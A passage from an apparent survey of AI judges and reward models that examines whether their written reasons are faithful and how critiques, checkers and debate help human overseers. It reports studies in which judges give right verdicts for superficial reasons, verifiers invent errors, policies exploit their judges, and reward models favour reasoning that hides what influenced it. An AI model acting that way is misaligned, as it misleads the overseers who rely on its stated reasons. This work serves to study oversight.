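How much faithfulness matters depends on the verdict. If a judge rejects the forty-page proof because a lemma on page 12 fails for n = 2, and a mathematician confirms that it does, the proof is wrong however the judge came to reject it. An approval that says "every step follows" gives the mathematician nothing comparable to confirm, so its reliability depends on how the judge reached it, and the judge may have approved the proof because it looked professional. Faithfulness also matters for predicting the judge's other verdicts. If a judge's written reasons cite word count but it actually penalises clumsy openings, it will pass an overlong reply that opens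 gracefully.

Some studies use "faithful" in another sense. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls an answer faithful if it agrees with its supporting documents. Such an answer can still be wrong. For example, an answer that says *1984* was written in 1949 can be faithful to a document that gives 1949 as the year of publication.

### The same verdict for different reasons

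Wang, Liu and colleagues, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, measured aptness in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (February 2026). They took 1,000 examples from HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons in which expert annotators explained their preferences. The examples covered general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 split the explanations into atomic reasons, each making one point that could be checked against the replies. It also merged duplicates and dropped vague remarks. The researchers kept examples with three to seven reasons, with an average of 4.4.

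The judge under test lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. A second language model compares the judge's list with the human one. It scores each match from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the judge found the same fault with the same evidence, and 0 means that it missed the fault or mentioned it only vaguely. Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one human reason, so a sweeping remark can't earn credit for several. If $S_k$ is the highest total score that any one-to-one matching gives for example $k$, and $n_k$ is the number of human reasons, then rationale consistency over $N$ examples is

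$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

Suppose people gave three reasons against the salty-sea reply: it exceeds the limit, it misstates its own length, and it opens clumsily. A judge that writes only "it handles length badly, both in fact and in what it claims" covers two of these but can get credit for only one, so it scores at most 0.33.

One of the study's examples is a request for advertisements for "Tips", on the theme of playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit 100". The experts preferred Response B. They noted that Response A never names the product, uses hashtags and goes over 100 characters, and that Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose Response B. o3's explanation included three of these four points, missing only the hashtags, while o3-mini's included none. The reasons in o3-mini's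 explanation were that Response B has a heading announcing advertisements of under 100 characters, emoji and clearly labelled options, and that Response A doesn't refer to a character count.

Those remarks about the heading are true but not apt. A judge that credits the heading without counting would also credit the phrase "in exactly twenty words". The human list is also disputable, because "count limit 100" might have meant words, and Response A has only about 65.

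Across 19 language models, the best rationale consistency was about 0.4. Models with similar accuracy could differ widely in consistency. o3-mini's was almost 50% below o3's, and Gemini 3 Flash's was also well below Gemini 3 Pro's. The ranking seems fairly robust, since scores hardly changed when DeepSeek-R1 did the matching instead of a Qwen model, and the order of the models was similar on 207 creative-writing examples with different annotators.

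The figure of 0.4 is harder to interpret than the ranking. A second person wouldn't give all the same reasons as the first, and the human lists combine comments from several annotators, so even a careful person might score well below 1. GPT-5 was also instructed to keep only faults, so a judge gets no credit for naming a real strength. The measure counts the human reasons that a judge recovers but deducts nothing for reasons it invents, so a judge that adds two false reasons to three apt ones can score as well as one that adds two trivial reasons.

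Wang and colleagues call right verdicts for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but the term usually refers more narrowly to a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Nothing in the study suggests that o3-mini had such a strategy. It gave superficial reasons, which rationale consistency can detect, but the measure can't show whether a model's stated reasons produced its verdict. For example, o3 might have chosen Response B for its layout and then found three good reasons for the choice.

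### How reasons decay when training rewards only verdicts

Reinforcement learning that checks only the verdict leaves the reasons free to get worse. Wang and colleagues tested whether they do. They trained judges with GRPO in two ways, once with a reward for the right verdict alone and once with that reward multiplied by a score for the reasons:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k$$

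$R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$th reason matches a human reason and 0 if it doesn't, $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match, and $n$ is the number of human reasons. If there are four human reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If the first two match, it is 0.5, so the judge scores higher by putting its best reasons first. A right verdict with no matching reasons scores 0.

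The judge can also learn from examples on which all its verdicts are right, because the combined reward still favours chains with better reasons. One weakness is that a false reason after the last match doesn't lower the reward, and the researchers didn't limit the number of reasons during training.

| | Before training | Verdict rewarded | Verdict and reasons rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
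| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that praise one reply without comparing it to the other | 18% | 62% | 0.05% |

During training, the two judges earned almost the same reward for their verdicts, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the change in their reasons. The verdict-only judge came to cite less evidence, such as the location of an error, and to make more remarks like "Response B is more detailed". Wang and colleagues argue that careful checking takes effort and hardly raises the verdict reward, so the judge learns easier cues that pick the same winner. They also suggest that the judge often decides first and then praises its choice, but the wording of the reasons can't establish this claim about faithfulness.

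The human lists contain only faults, so praise could almost never be rewarded. This makes the near-disappearance of one-sided praise under the combined reward less impressive than it looks. For the same reason, part of the fall from 0.25 to 0.21 might reflect a switch from criticism to praise, which can't count towards the measure.

Rewarding the reasons also improved the verdicts. Compared with verdict-only training, it raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 83.6% to 86.7% for a 14-billion-parameter judge and from 84.9% to 87.1% for a 30-billion-parameter one. The gains on JudgeBench were larger, from 70.0% to 79.1% for the smaller judge and from 75.7% to 82.0% for the larger one. The comparison isn't quite even, because the human reasons gave the judges much more information per example than a single label does.

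The researchers then trained a policy with each version of the larger judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge scored 62.0%, and the one trained with the judge that had also learned from reasons scored 69.1%. On hard prompts, the scores were 19.1% and 21.2%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Liu and colleagues' deceptive policy also did well on this benchmark, so human readers need to confirm a high score there.

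Rewarding only the reasons failed because the judge learned to list reasons that matched the human ones and then gave verdicts that contradicted them. Training can therefore produce good but unfaithful reasons, which don't influence the verdict. Multiplying the reward for reasons by the reward for verdicts makes good reasons and correct verdicts appear together, but it doesn't ensure that the reasons lead to the verdicts.

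*R-Align* offers partly independent evidence of the decay. It measures how often a judge reaches the right verdict but misses the main reason in a reference explanation. In one example, a judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went terribly, but only because the reply uses bullet points. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised the share of such cases from 40% to 47% on HelpSteer3, and by about nine points on two other benchmarks. Rewarding reasons as well lowered it to 29% on HelpSteer3. For Qwen3-8B, verdict-only training changed the share by only about one or two points, and on one benchmark the share fell, so this kind of training risks decay but doesn't always cause it.

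The two judges that R-Align compared in policy training had nearly equal accuracy but differed in how often they gave the wrong reasons for right verdicts. On HelpSteer3, the 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model, whose policy collapsed, did so for 59% of its right verdicts. The untrained Qwen3-14B, whose policy kept improving, did so for 40%. This fits the idea that a policy learns to exploit whatever superficial features its judge rewards. But the judges also differ in size and training, and a comparison of only two judges can't establish a cause.

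Collecting human reasons is the expensive part of Wang and colleagues' method. They doubt that language models can supply the reasons yet, because the best models recover only about 40% of what people cite. In R-Align, a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote most of the reference explanations after seeing the right verdict. It then decided whether other judges' reasons matched them. Unsurprisingly, Gemini 3 Pro's own reasons matched best, differing from the reference in under 6% of the verdicts it got right. People can't supply reasons for outputs they can't judge, and a model that explains a verdict it has already seen may be producing the same rationalisation that the method is meant to detect.

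### Testing whether the reasons produced the verdict

To test faithfulness, an experimenter has to change the reasoning and see whether the verdict moves. In one of the chains described earlier, the judge counts 23 words in the salty-sea reply and then gives "Yes" a probability of 0.05. The experimenter could change the count to 19, leave the reply alone, and let the judge continue from the altered chain $z'$. The effect of the edit is

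$$P(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,z') - P(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,z)$$

If the probability rises to 0.9, the count mattered, but if it stays near 0.05, something else may have decided the verdict. The experimenter could also cut the written reasoning off halfway or replace it with reasoning about a different reply.

Neither outcome is conclusive. The verdict might stay the same because either of two reasons was enough to support it and the edit removed only one, or because the judge reread the reply and corrected the count. If the verdict changes, that shows only that the text influences it. LatentRM's scorer, for example, could rely heavily on the phrase "a touch long" but interpret it in a way that no reader would guess.

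No published study appears to have edited, cut or replaced a judge's own reasoning in this way. The closest experiments on judges either remove the reasoning altogether or change what the judge reads.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges that were told to give a verdict with no explanation. On easy comparisons, their verdicts generally became less consistent. On hard ones the results varied. Qwen3-30B got much worse, while a few of the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, changed little or even improved slightly. So the text does affect verdicts, at least for some judges, but it probably leaves most verdicts unchanged. When Zhang and colleagues switched on long reasoning in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy rose from 82.0% to 86.5%, which means the model was right both with and without it on at least 68.5% of pairs. Even on those pairs,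 the long reasoning may have produced the verdict when it was present, since a judge can reach the same conclusion in two different ways.

The quality of two replies doesn't depend on which comes first, so if a judge's verdict changes when they are swapped, something outside its stated reasons affected the verdict, unless those reasons mention order. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *Judging the Justification* that an untrained Llama-3.1-8B judge chose the same reply in both orders for only 61% of HelpSteer3 pairs, and Qwen3-8B did so for 68%. Random variation between runs may account for some of the changes. In the rest, at least one set of reasons omits the factor that changed the verdict.

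In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five open models with seven to nine billion parameters compare two summaries of a document. In most tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so neither was better. The researchers labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by older software, then swapped the labels without changing the texts. When the models saw false labels first and then the true ones, they changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases.

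That figure should be discounted somewhat because judges in the basic version almost never declared a tie, so any nudge could reverse their choice between equal summaries. They also gave the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation can't have produced the verdict. The experiment is therefore better evidence about explanations given on request than about judges that reason first.

In a related test, researchers padded one summary with redundant text, which moved the basic judges' verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points. When the researchers asked for more structured reasons, by telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, the shift grew to 9 to 14 points, and the wording of 48% to 70% of the explanations favoured the padding.

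In the most resistant version, the judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting the texts as evidence. It must finalize these notes before scoring, and it scores from them alone. The padding moved its verdicts by at most 2 points. It also declared ties on over 80% of equal pairs, which is correct but leaves fewer verdicts to sway. Tapwal and colleagues regard this stability as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. They did not test the effect of changing the reasoning itself, only the cues around the texts.

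Two other results also suggest that a judge's text can have little effect on its verdict, though both were by-products of other experiments. CLoud's scores stayed stable across different critiques, and BR-RM lost little accuracy when it skipped reasoning.

### Evidence from reasoning models in general

Direct tests on judges are missing, so the best available evidence comes from models that answer questions or play games. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes two tests of the kind missing for judges. One prompts the model for its decision after each successive part of its reasoning, to find when the decision stops changing. The other deletes one part and measures, by KL divergence, how much the later answer probabilities change. Earlier studies it cites found that decisions settle early and that the remaining text has little causal effect.

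The reasoning and the answer can also disagree openly. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) pressured Qwen3-32B to abandon correct answers. On three sets of questions, the model's reasoning still reached the correct answer in 50% to 55% of the cases where its final answer first changed. Grade-school mathematics was the main exception, so the pattern depends on the task. A judge might behave similarly when a reply contains forceful claims about its own quality, though nobody has tested that.

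In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable, meaning that a reader can learn less from it about what the model is doing. The statement is about a policy model, so it isn't evidence about reward models, but it would matter to a developer who built a judge from such a model.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret some of this work. In a common test, they plant a hint in a question and count the reasoning as unfaithful if the model follows the hint without mentioning it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Similarly, a judge might leave out something that influenced its verdict, even though the verdict also depends on the reasons it gives. Its explanation would be incomplete, which is a smaller fault than fabrication, but an overseer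 looking for bias would still want to know about the missing influence.

### Checking the critique

Since faithfulness is hard to test, developers have mostly tried to make sure that a judge's reasons are true. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a system that writes and verifies mathematical proofs. A verifier rewarded only for giving proofs the right mark can correctly give a poor proof a low mark but invent an error to justify it. DeepSeek therefore added a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the errors described in a critique are real. The verifier loses reward for invented errors, and DeepSeek reports that this largely reduced them.

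The meta-verifier's task is narrower than the verifier's. If a critique lists a gap on page 12 of a forty-page proof, the meta-verifier can go straight to that page. But checking the listed faults doesn't reveal the ones the critique leaves out, and a critique that wrongly approves a proof may list no faults to check.

Sun and colleagues try to cover omissions as well. Their method, DeCert, checks three things without any reference explanation. It checks whether each claim in a judge's reasons has support in the replies and whether each inference follows. It compares the reasons with a list of up to six important issues, which another language model draws up without seeing the judge's reasons or verdict. And it asks whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict. Each criterion has a weight $w_k$, and the claims that pass the check limit how far the chosen reply can be ahead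 or behind on it, from +1 to −1. The worst case for the verdict is

$$B = \sum_k w_k L_k$$

where $L_k$ is the lowest value that the verified claims allow. For general requests, the weights are 0.30 for correctness, 0.30 for following instructions, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose a judge prefers a genuine twenty-word reply to the 23-word one. It shows that the shorter reply is fully ahead on instructions and level on correctness, and mentions nothing else. The chosen reply could still be far behind on the other two criteria, so $B$ = 0.30 − 0.25 − 0.15 = −0.10 and the reasons don't secure the verdict. If the judge also establishes that the replies are equally complete, $B$ rises to 0.15 and they do.

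Sun and colleagues used these checks to rank judgements with the same correct verdict, and trained judges to prefer the better-argued ones. They then edited replies to change an important issue. The Llama judge updated its assessment of that issue in 89% of cases, compared with 65% before training, and the share of judgements that repeated an outdated claim fell from 34% to 11%. The Qwen judge improved in the same way. This is good evidence that training made the reasons depend more on what the replies contain, but it is no evidence that the verdict depends on the reasons, and Sun and colleagues state that they haven't shown this.

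All these methods use one model to check another, so the checking model must itself be tested. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) shows that such a model can be too lenient. Language models explained why a system had denied requests, each for more than one reason. An exact check determined whether changing the facts named in an explanation would have reversed the denial. Three language-model judges, asked whether the stated reasons were correct, gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings barely separated faithful explanations from the rest. Given one of each, they would have rated the faithful one higher about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

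The wording of the question mattered a great deal. When the researchers asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed, one judge separated valid from invalid explanations 97% of the time. A checker may therefore do better with a concrete question about consequences than with a general one about correctness. But the researchers needed an exact check to find out which judge they could trust with that question, and no such check is available for a forty-page proof.

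Other studies find different weaknesses in checkers. In the hint experiments, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* compared two models with human annotators on whether a piece of reasoning admits that a hint influenced it. When gpt-oss-20b reported such an admission, it was right only 36% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. In 63% to 71% of comparisons in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), GPT-4o, acting as a reward model, preferred responses that hid the influence of a cue to responses that admitted it. Using such a checker to train a judge's reasons would reward the judge for hiding what influenced its verdict.

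Developers can test a checker without relying on a second checker by planting known errors. *C2-Faith* (2026) corrupts a step in some chains of reasoning, deletes steps from others, and measures whether language-model judges notice. The best judge varied by task, so passing one such test doesn't reliably predict passing another. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the ones a judge makes itself.

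### A misleading reason or no reason

A scalar reward model can't mislead anyone about its reasons, because it gives none. Its overseer knows that the score is unexplained and can fall back on the model's record, on changing the input, or on looking inside the network. A written reason might seem to be worth having in addition, even if it is sometimes wrong. Whether it is depends on how much more often convincing reasons accompany right verdicts than wrong ones:

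$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid \text{reason})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid \text{reason})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{reason}\mid \text{right})}{P(\text{reason}\mid \text{wrong})}$$

Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time, and writes a convincing reason for 95% of its right verdicts and 80% of its wrong ones. Reading a convincing reason should raise an overseer's confidence only from 90% to about 91%. An overseer who becomes certain after reading it is worse off than one who saw only the score. If the overseer can check the reason, and only 20% of wrong verdicts come with a reason that passes the check, confidence can justifiably rise to nearly 98%.

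Anyone can make that check on the salty-sea reply by counting. An overseer can then spot a false reason within a minute and learn of a fault in the judge that a bare score would have hidden. With a long agent log, a true but minor reason may do more harm than a false one, because an overseer who confirms it may stop reading before reaching a more serious fault in the log.

An overseer who can't follow a proof can judge the reason given for a verdict only by its plausibility, and plausible reasoning persuades even readers whose job is to assess it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that language-model judges can be swayed by the reasoning attached to an answer when they should be verifying that reasoning, and critiques can mislead people too. Training can make this worse, because a policy that learns to elicit approving explanations from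 its judge makes convincing reasons more common among wrong verdicts. If convincing reasons become more common among wrong verdicts than among right ones, a convincing reason should lower the overseer's confidence in the verdict.

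## Critiques as help for human judges

Checking a flaw that somebody has pointed out takes less time and skill than finding it, so proponents of written reasoning hope that overseers can often check whether a critique is correct, not just judge how plausible it sounds.

### Checking a flaw instead of finding it

Suppose a policy writes a 3,000-line program that should let users open files only in the folder "/safedir", but line 1,840 accepts any path that begins with the text "/safedir". If a scalar reward model gives the program a low score, a reviewer may need a day to find the reason. A critique could identify line 1,840 and point out that "/safedir-private/payroll" begins with the same text. The reviewer can then check this in a minute by trying to open that path, without having to trust the critic. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) shows a critic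 model catching this fault in a short function that ChatGPT wrote.

Suppose the critique instead warns that two users uploading files at the same moment could corrupt the program's index. To check this, the reviewer has to find every part of the program that touches the index and work out every order in which those parts can run, which may take as long as reviewing the program without help. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that some questions never get easier when broken down. For example, a plan to solve climate change raises complex economic questions whose answers may depend on predictions about climate change.

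Computer science has a similar asymmetry. A Hamiltonian cycle, the kind of route that Razin and colleagues used to test log-ratio rewards, is easier to check than to find, but nobody knows a comparably short way to prove that a large network has none. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a related difference in factual knowledge: picking a name from a list is easier than remembering it. Checking is easier for some claims, but an overseer can't assume that this holds for every claim.

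In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues made an early proposal for using models to help people judge, called recursive reward modelling. People first train a model on a task they can judge, such as finding faults in short programs. That model helps them judge a harder task, and their assisted judgements train the next model, which helps with an even harder one. According to Saunders and colleagues, the key assumption is that people can judge the help more easily than the task itself. If the first critic overlooks some kind of fault, the assisted judgements may also miss it, and the next model can learn to produce it.

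*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) applies the idea to critiques themselves. It proposes that a critique of a critique is easier to judge than the original critique, and that the same holds at each further level. It describes its experiments with people and models as promising. For the warning about the index, though, the reviewer would have the same work to do if the second critique were just "the first critique is wrong".

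### What people found with a model's help

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested the first step of such a scheme in 2022. Labellers read a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and listed every flaw they could find. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques by a language model, which they could use, edit or ignore. A third of the summaries came from the same model, a third from people who tried to write good ones, and a third from people who deliberately included a flaw that was hard to spot.

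Labellers found about 50% more flaws when they had critiques to help them. They found the planted flaws 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. Each figure has a standard error of five points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Assisted labellers found a flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for unassisted labellers.

The researchers worried that labellers might be accepting false criticisms. They asked the people who wrote the misleading summaries to check the flaws that labellers had listed, and the writers accepted 71% of those listed with help and 73% of those listed without it. With help, the number of valid flaws listed per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the number of invalid ones, calculated from the same figures, rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

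Most of the additional flaws were minor, and many were omissions. The labellers could also do the task without help in about ten minutes, so the experiment doesn't show that critiques would help with a text too hard for them to understand.

### Flaws a model detects but doesn't describe

Saunders and colleagues then asked whether a model can describe every flaw it detects. They sampled two answers to the same question and chose the better one in two ways. In the first, the model gave a probability that each answer was flawed, as an answer-only judge would. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person rated how severe the stated flaw was, and the answer with the less severe flaw won. The difference between the methods is

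$$\text{gap} = q_{\text{score}} - q_{\text{critique}}$$

where $q_{\text{score}}$ is the average quality of the answers chosen by the model's probabilities and $q_{\text{critique}}$ is the average quality of those chosen by its critiques. If the first method chose answers that people rated 4.9 out of 7 on average, and the second chose answers they rated 4.7, the gap would be 0.2. A positive gap suggests that the model's critiques leave out something that its probabilities reflect.

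The gap was positive for summaries and for a type of logic puzzle, and negative for addition and multiple-choice reading questions. For summaries, it was about the same size in the most capable models as in the weaker ones.

The strongest case for implicit scoring is that it can penalise flaws that a judge detects but can't describe. If a reward depends only on flaws the judge can describe, a policy isn't penalised for the others, and training may make them more common. A reasoning reward model can also penalise them in principle, because its verdict depends on the whole reply as well as on its written reasons. But a judge that has just written that it found no fault will probably approve the reply, and a person who relies on the critique won't learn about the flaw.

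Part of the gap may reflect bias instead of knowledge. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognise a labeller's writing style and have learned that this labeller often writes poor summaries. Its probability would then be right more often than its critiques, even though it wasn't based on any flaw in the summary itself. A policy could exploit that bias by imitating a better labeller's style.

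Nobody appears to have repeated this measurement on the models of 2025 or 2026. Three recent studies measured related gaps, with mixed implications.

- *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted mistakes into models' chains of reasoning. The models sometimes recovered and gave the right final answer without mentioning the mistake. By adjusting a particular direction in the hidden states, the researchers could strengthen or weaken this error detection. So a model can detect an error and write nothing about it, although it might have described the error if asked.
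- *RPCBench* (2026) gave seven reasoning models requests for recommendations that rested on faulty premises. When a model's reasoning identified the fault, its final answer failed to mention it 27% of the time. The share ranged from 12% to 73% across four groups of errors. These models could put the fault into words, so a person who read the reasoning would have seen it, but one who read only the answer would not.
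- *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) found something close to the reverse in 15 models that checked clinical notes for errors. The models' most common failure was to report an error both in a note that had one and in its correct counterpart. In an average of 70% of these failures, the evidence that the model cited from the faulty note included the sentence with the error. The text could therefore direct a doctor to the right place even though the verdicts couldn't separate the two notes.

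The clinical result supports using written reasons, because a score alone would have hidden what the models found, but the silent corrections support implicit scoring. Neither study shows how much information a current judge has that it can't describe.

### Critics for code

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. Reliable training labels are hard to get when reviewers miss bugs, so the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. They could easily tell which critiques had caught the bug because they knew where it was. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train CriticGPT.

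CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the group that labelled ChatGPT's training data, had a median of five years' Python experience, and spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the reviewers' more than 80% of the time. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of comparisons. These comparisons were with human critiques according to the paper's abstract, but with ChatGPT's critiques according to OpenAI's announcement.

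The critic also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints far more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false claims. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

$$s + \lambda k$$

where $s$ is the reward model's score, $k$ is the number of passages the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ sets the value of thoroughness. Suppose one critique has two comments and scores 1.0, and another has five comments and scores 0.7. With $\lambda = 0$, the first wins. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the second wins by 1.7 to 1.4. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would most improve the labels that people give.

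People who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT alone. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were no more thorough than the model's, so the people contributed mainly by removing false claims.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique and decided in 24% of cases that it deserved a substantially lower rating. Second reviewers who had no critique decided this for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison exaggerates how much critiques help reviewers, because reviewers saw critiques only for answers where the critic had reported a problem, and these probably contained more flaws to begin with.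 Some reviewers may also have accepted a false criticism.

None of these experiments trained a policy on the assisted labels. McAleese and colleagues assume that labellers who catch more bugs will produce better policies, but they warn that critics may introduce biases. The programs were also short and had no faults that spread across many files.

### From an experiment to daily use

OpenAI later developed a code reviewer for everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe CriticGPT as unsuitable for deployment. The newer reviewer can read the whole code base and run programs. It also reports fewer problems, because its developers decided that users would ignore a reviewer that raised too many false alarms. They give the value of a comment as

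$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{check}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, any comment takes ten minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another fifteen minutes. A comment with an 80% chance of being correct saves 48 − 10 − 3 = 35 minutes on average. At 20%, the average is 12 − 10 − 12 = −10 minutes, a net loss. If checking takes 50 minutes, as it might for the warning about simultaneous uploads, even a comment with an 80% chance of being correct loses 5 minutes on average.

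OpenAI reports that the reviewer comments on 36% of the code changes written entirely by Codex, its coding system, and that authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on changes by people. An author may act on a comment that is wrong or ignore one that is right, so these response rates measure usefulness only indirectly. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may come to treat a review without comments as a guarantee.

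In another test, the reviewer caught a large share of known serious faults with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. This supports the idea that checking code takes less work than writing it. But the test included only faults that an earlier version of the reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it doesn't measure how well the reviewer catches faults that both miss. When the researchers reduced the reviewer's token budget, its performance also fell faster on code by Codex than on code by people.

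Trębacz and colleagues think the judge used in training should be separate from the reviewer that helps people check code. They want the judge to catch as many errors as possible, even if it raises false alarms, while the reviewer needs to be right nearly every time it comments. They also worry that a policy trained to score well with the reviewer might learn habits that make its code harder to review.

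### When an argument persuades people of a wrong answer

A reviewer can confirm a bug relatively easily by running the code. For many other claims, people have only the model's argument and whatever they can look up. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well people judge claims under those conditions. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. They told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always, which is also what an overseer usually knows about a reward model.

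In the first study, 192 people answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine, and Lojban, a constructed language. They chose an answer, discussed the question with a language model, and could then change their answer. The model answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Half of the participants first read an argument from the model for each option.

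Participants were right about 55% of the time before the discussion and 71% after it, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's answers. The discussions moved people towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less strongly than when it was right. For someone who began undecided, the average shift would raise confidence in the model's answer to about 82% when it was right and 69% when it was wrong.

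The second study gave people better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The freelancers read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, along with its reasoning, and then researched each question online for about twenty minutes. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4.

| Help | People | Average accuracy |
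|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and reasoning | 106 in both groups together | 74% |
| The same, plus points to investigate | | 73% |
| Online research only | 10 | 73% |

The list made no significant difference. Experts judged that only about 40% of its points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a group that received \$15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think that participants became more confident in the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it.

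The ten people who worked without GPT-4 had varied results. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, while two others scored 58% and 50%. The group is too small to conclude that the answers held capable people back, but its results do show that careful research could find many of the errors.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the data from Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment, in which people with a language model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were right less often. Many may have succeeded by answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy stops working when the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

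These participants were evaluating arguments for answers, not critiques, and the models dated from 2023. A critique that names one faulty line should be easier to check than a legal argument. But when a reasoning judge approves a reply, its written reasons are an argument for an answer, and an overseer who confirms a few steps could become too confident about the rest.

### Hearing the other side

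Debate is the best-known remedy for one-sided arguments. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides who is right. The proposal depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones when an equally capable opponent is looking for weaknesses.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 on questions about short stories that the judges hadn't read. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is correct half the time. According to Recchia and colleagues, judges in Khan's experiments did better with debates than with a consultant. As consultants became more capable, judges agreed with them more often and became less accurate. McAleese and colleagues report the opposite trend for debate, where judges were more accurate when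 the debaters were more persuasive.

Comparing debate with a consultant that is wrong half the time makes debate look better than it would in practice. Suppose, for example, that a judge with a consultant is right in 90% of the cases where the consultant is right and 30% of the cases where it is wrong. With a debate, the judge is right in 85% and 45% of those cases, respectively.

| How often the model is right | Judge's accuracy with a consultant | Judge's accuracy with a debate |
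|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 65% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |

Debate wins in the first row and ties in the second. It exposes more of the model's errors in both rows, which may matter most to an overseer.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found a pattern like this when less capable language models acted as judges. They let the model being judged choose which answer to defend, as it would in practice. Debate had no consistent overall advantage over a single argument, as Recchia and colleagues report, but judges did better with debate when the model had chosen the wrong answer and worse when it had chosen the right one. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, people who had read arguments for both options were also more accurate when the model was wrong. That result comes from an exploratory analysis, and the overall difference between the groups wasn't significant.

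A later paper, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested debates about code and logic and found that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rounds of rebuttal left the judge's performance almost unchanged. If this holds more widely, a single critique provides most of the benefit of a debate. Before developers use debate to label training data, the researchers advise them to check whether the critic is better than the judge at telling good answers from bad, and whether the judge verifies the critique or merely believes it.

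Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet shown that any such method helps human judges more than a frontier model's argument for the answer it actually favours.

### Labels from people who need help

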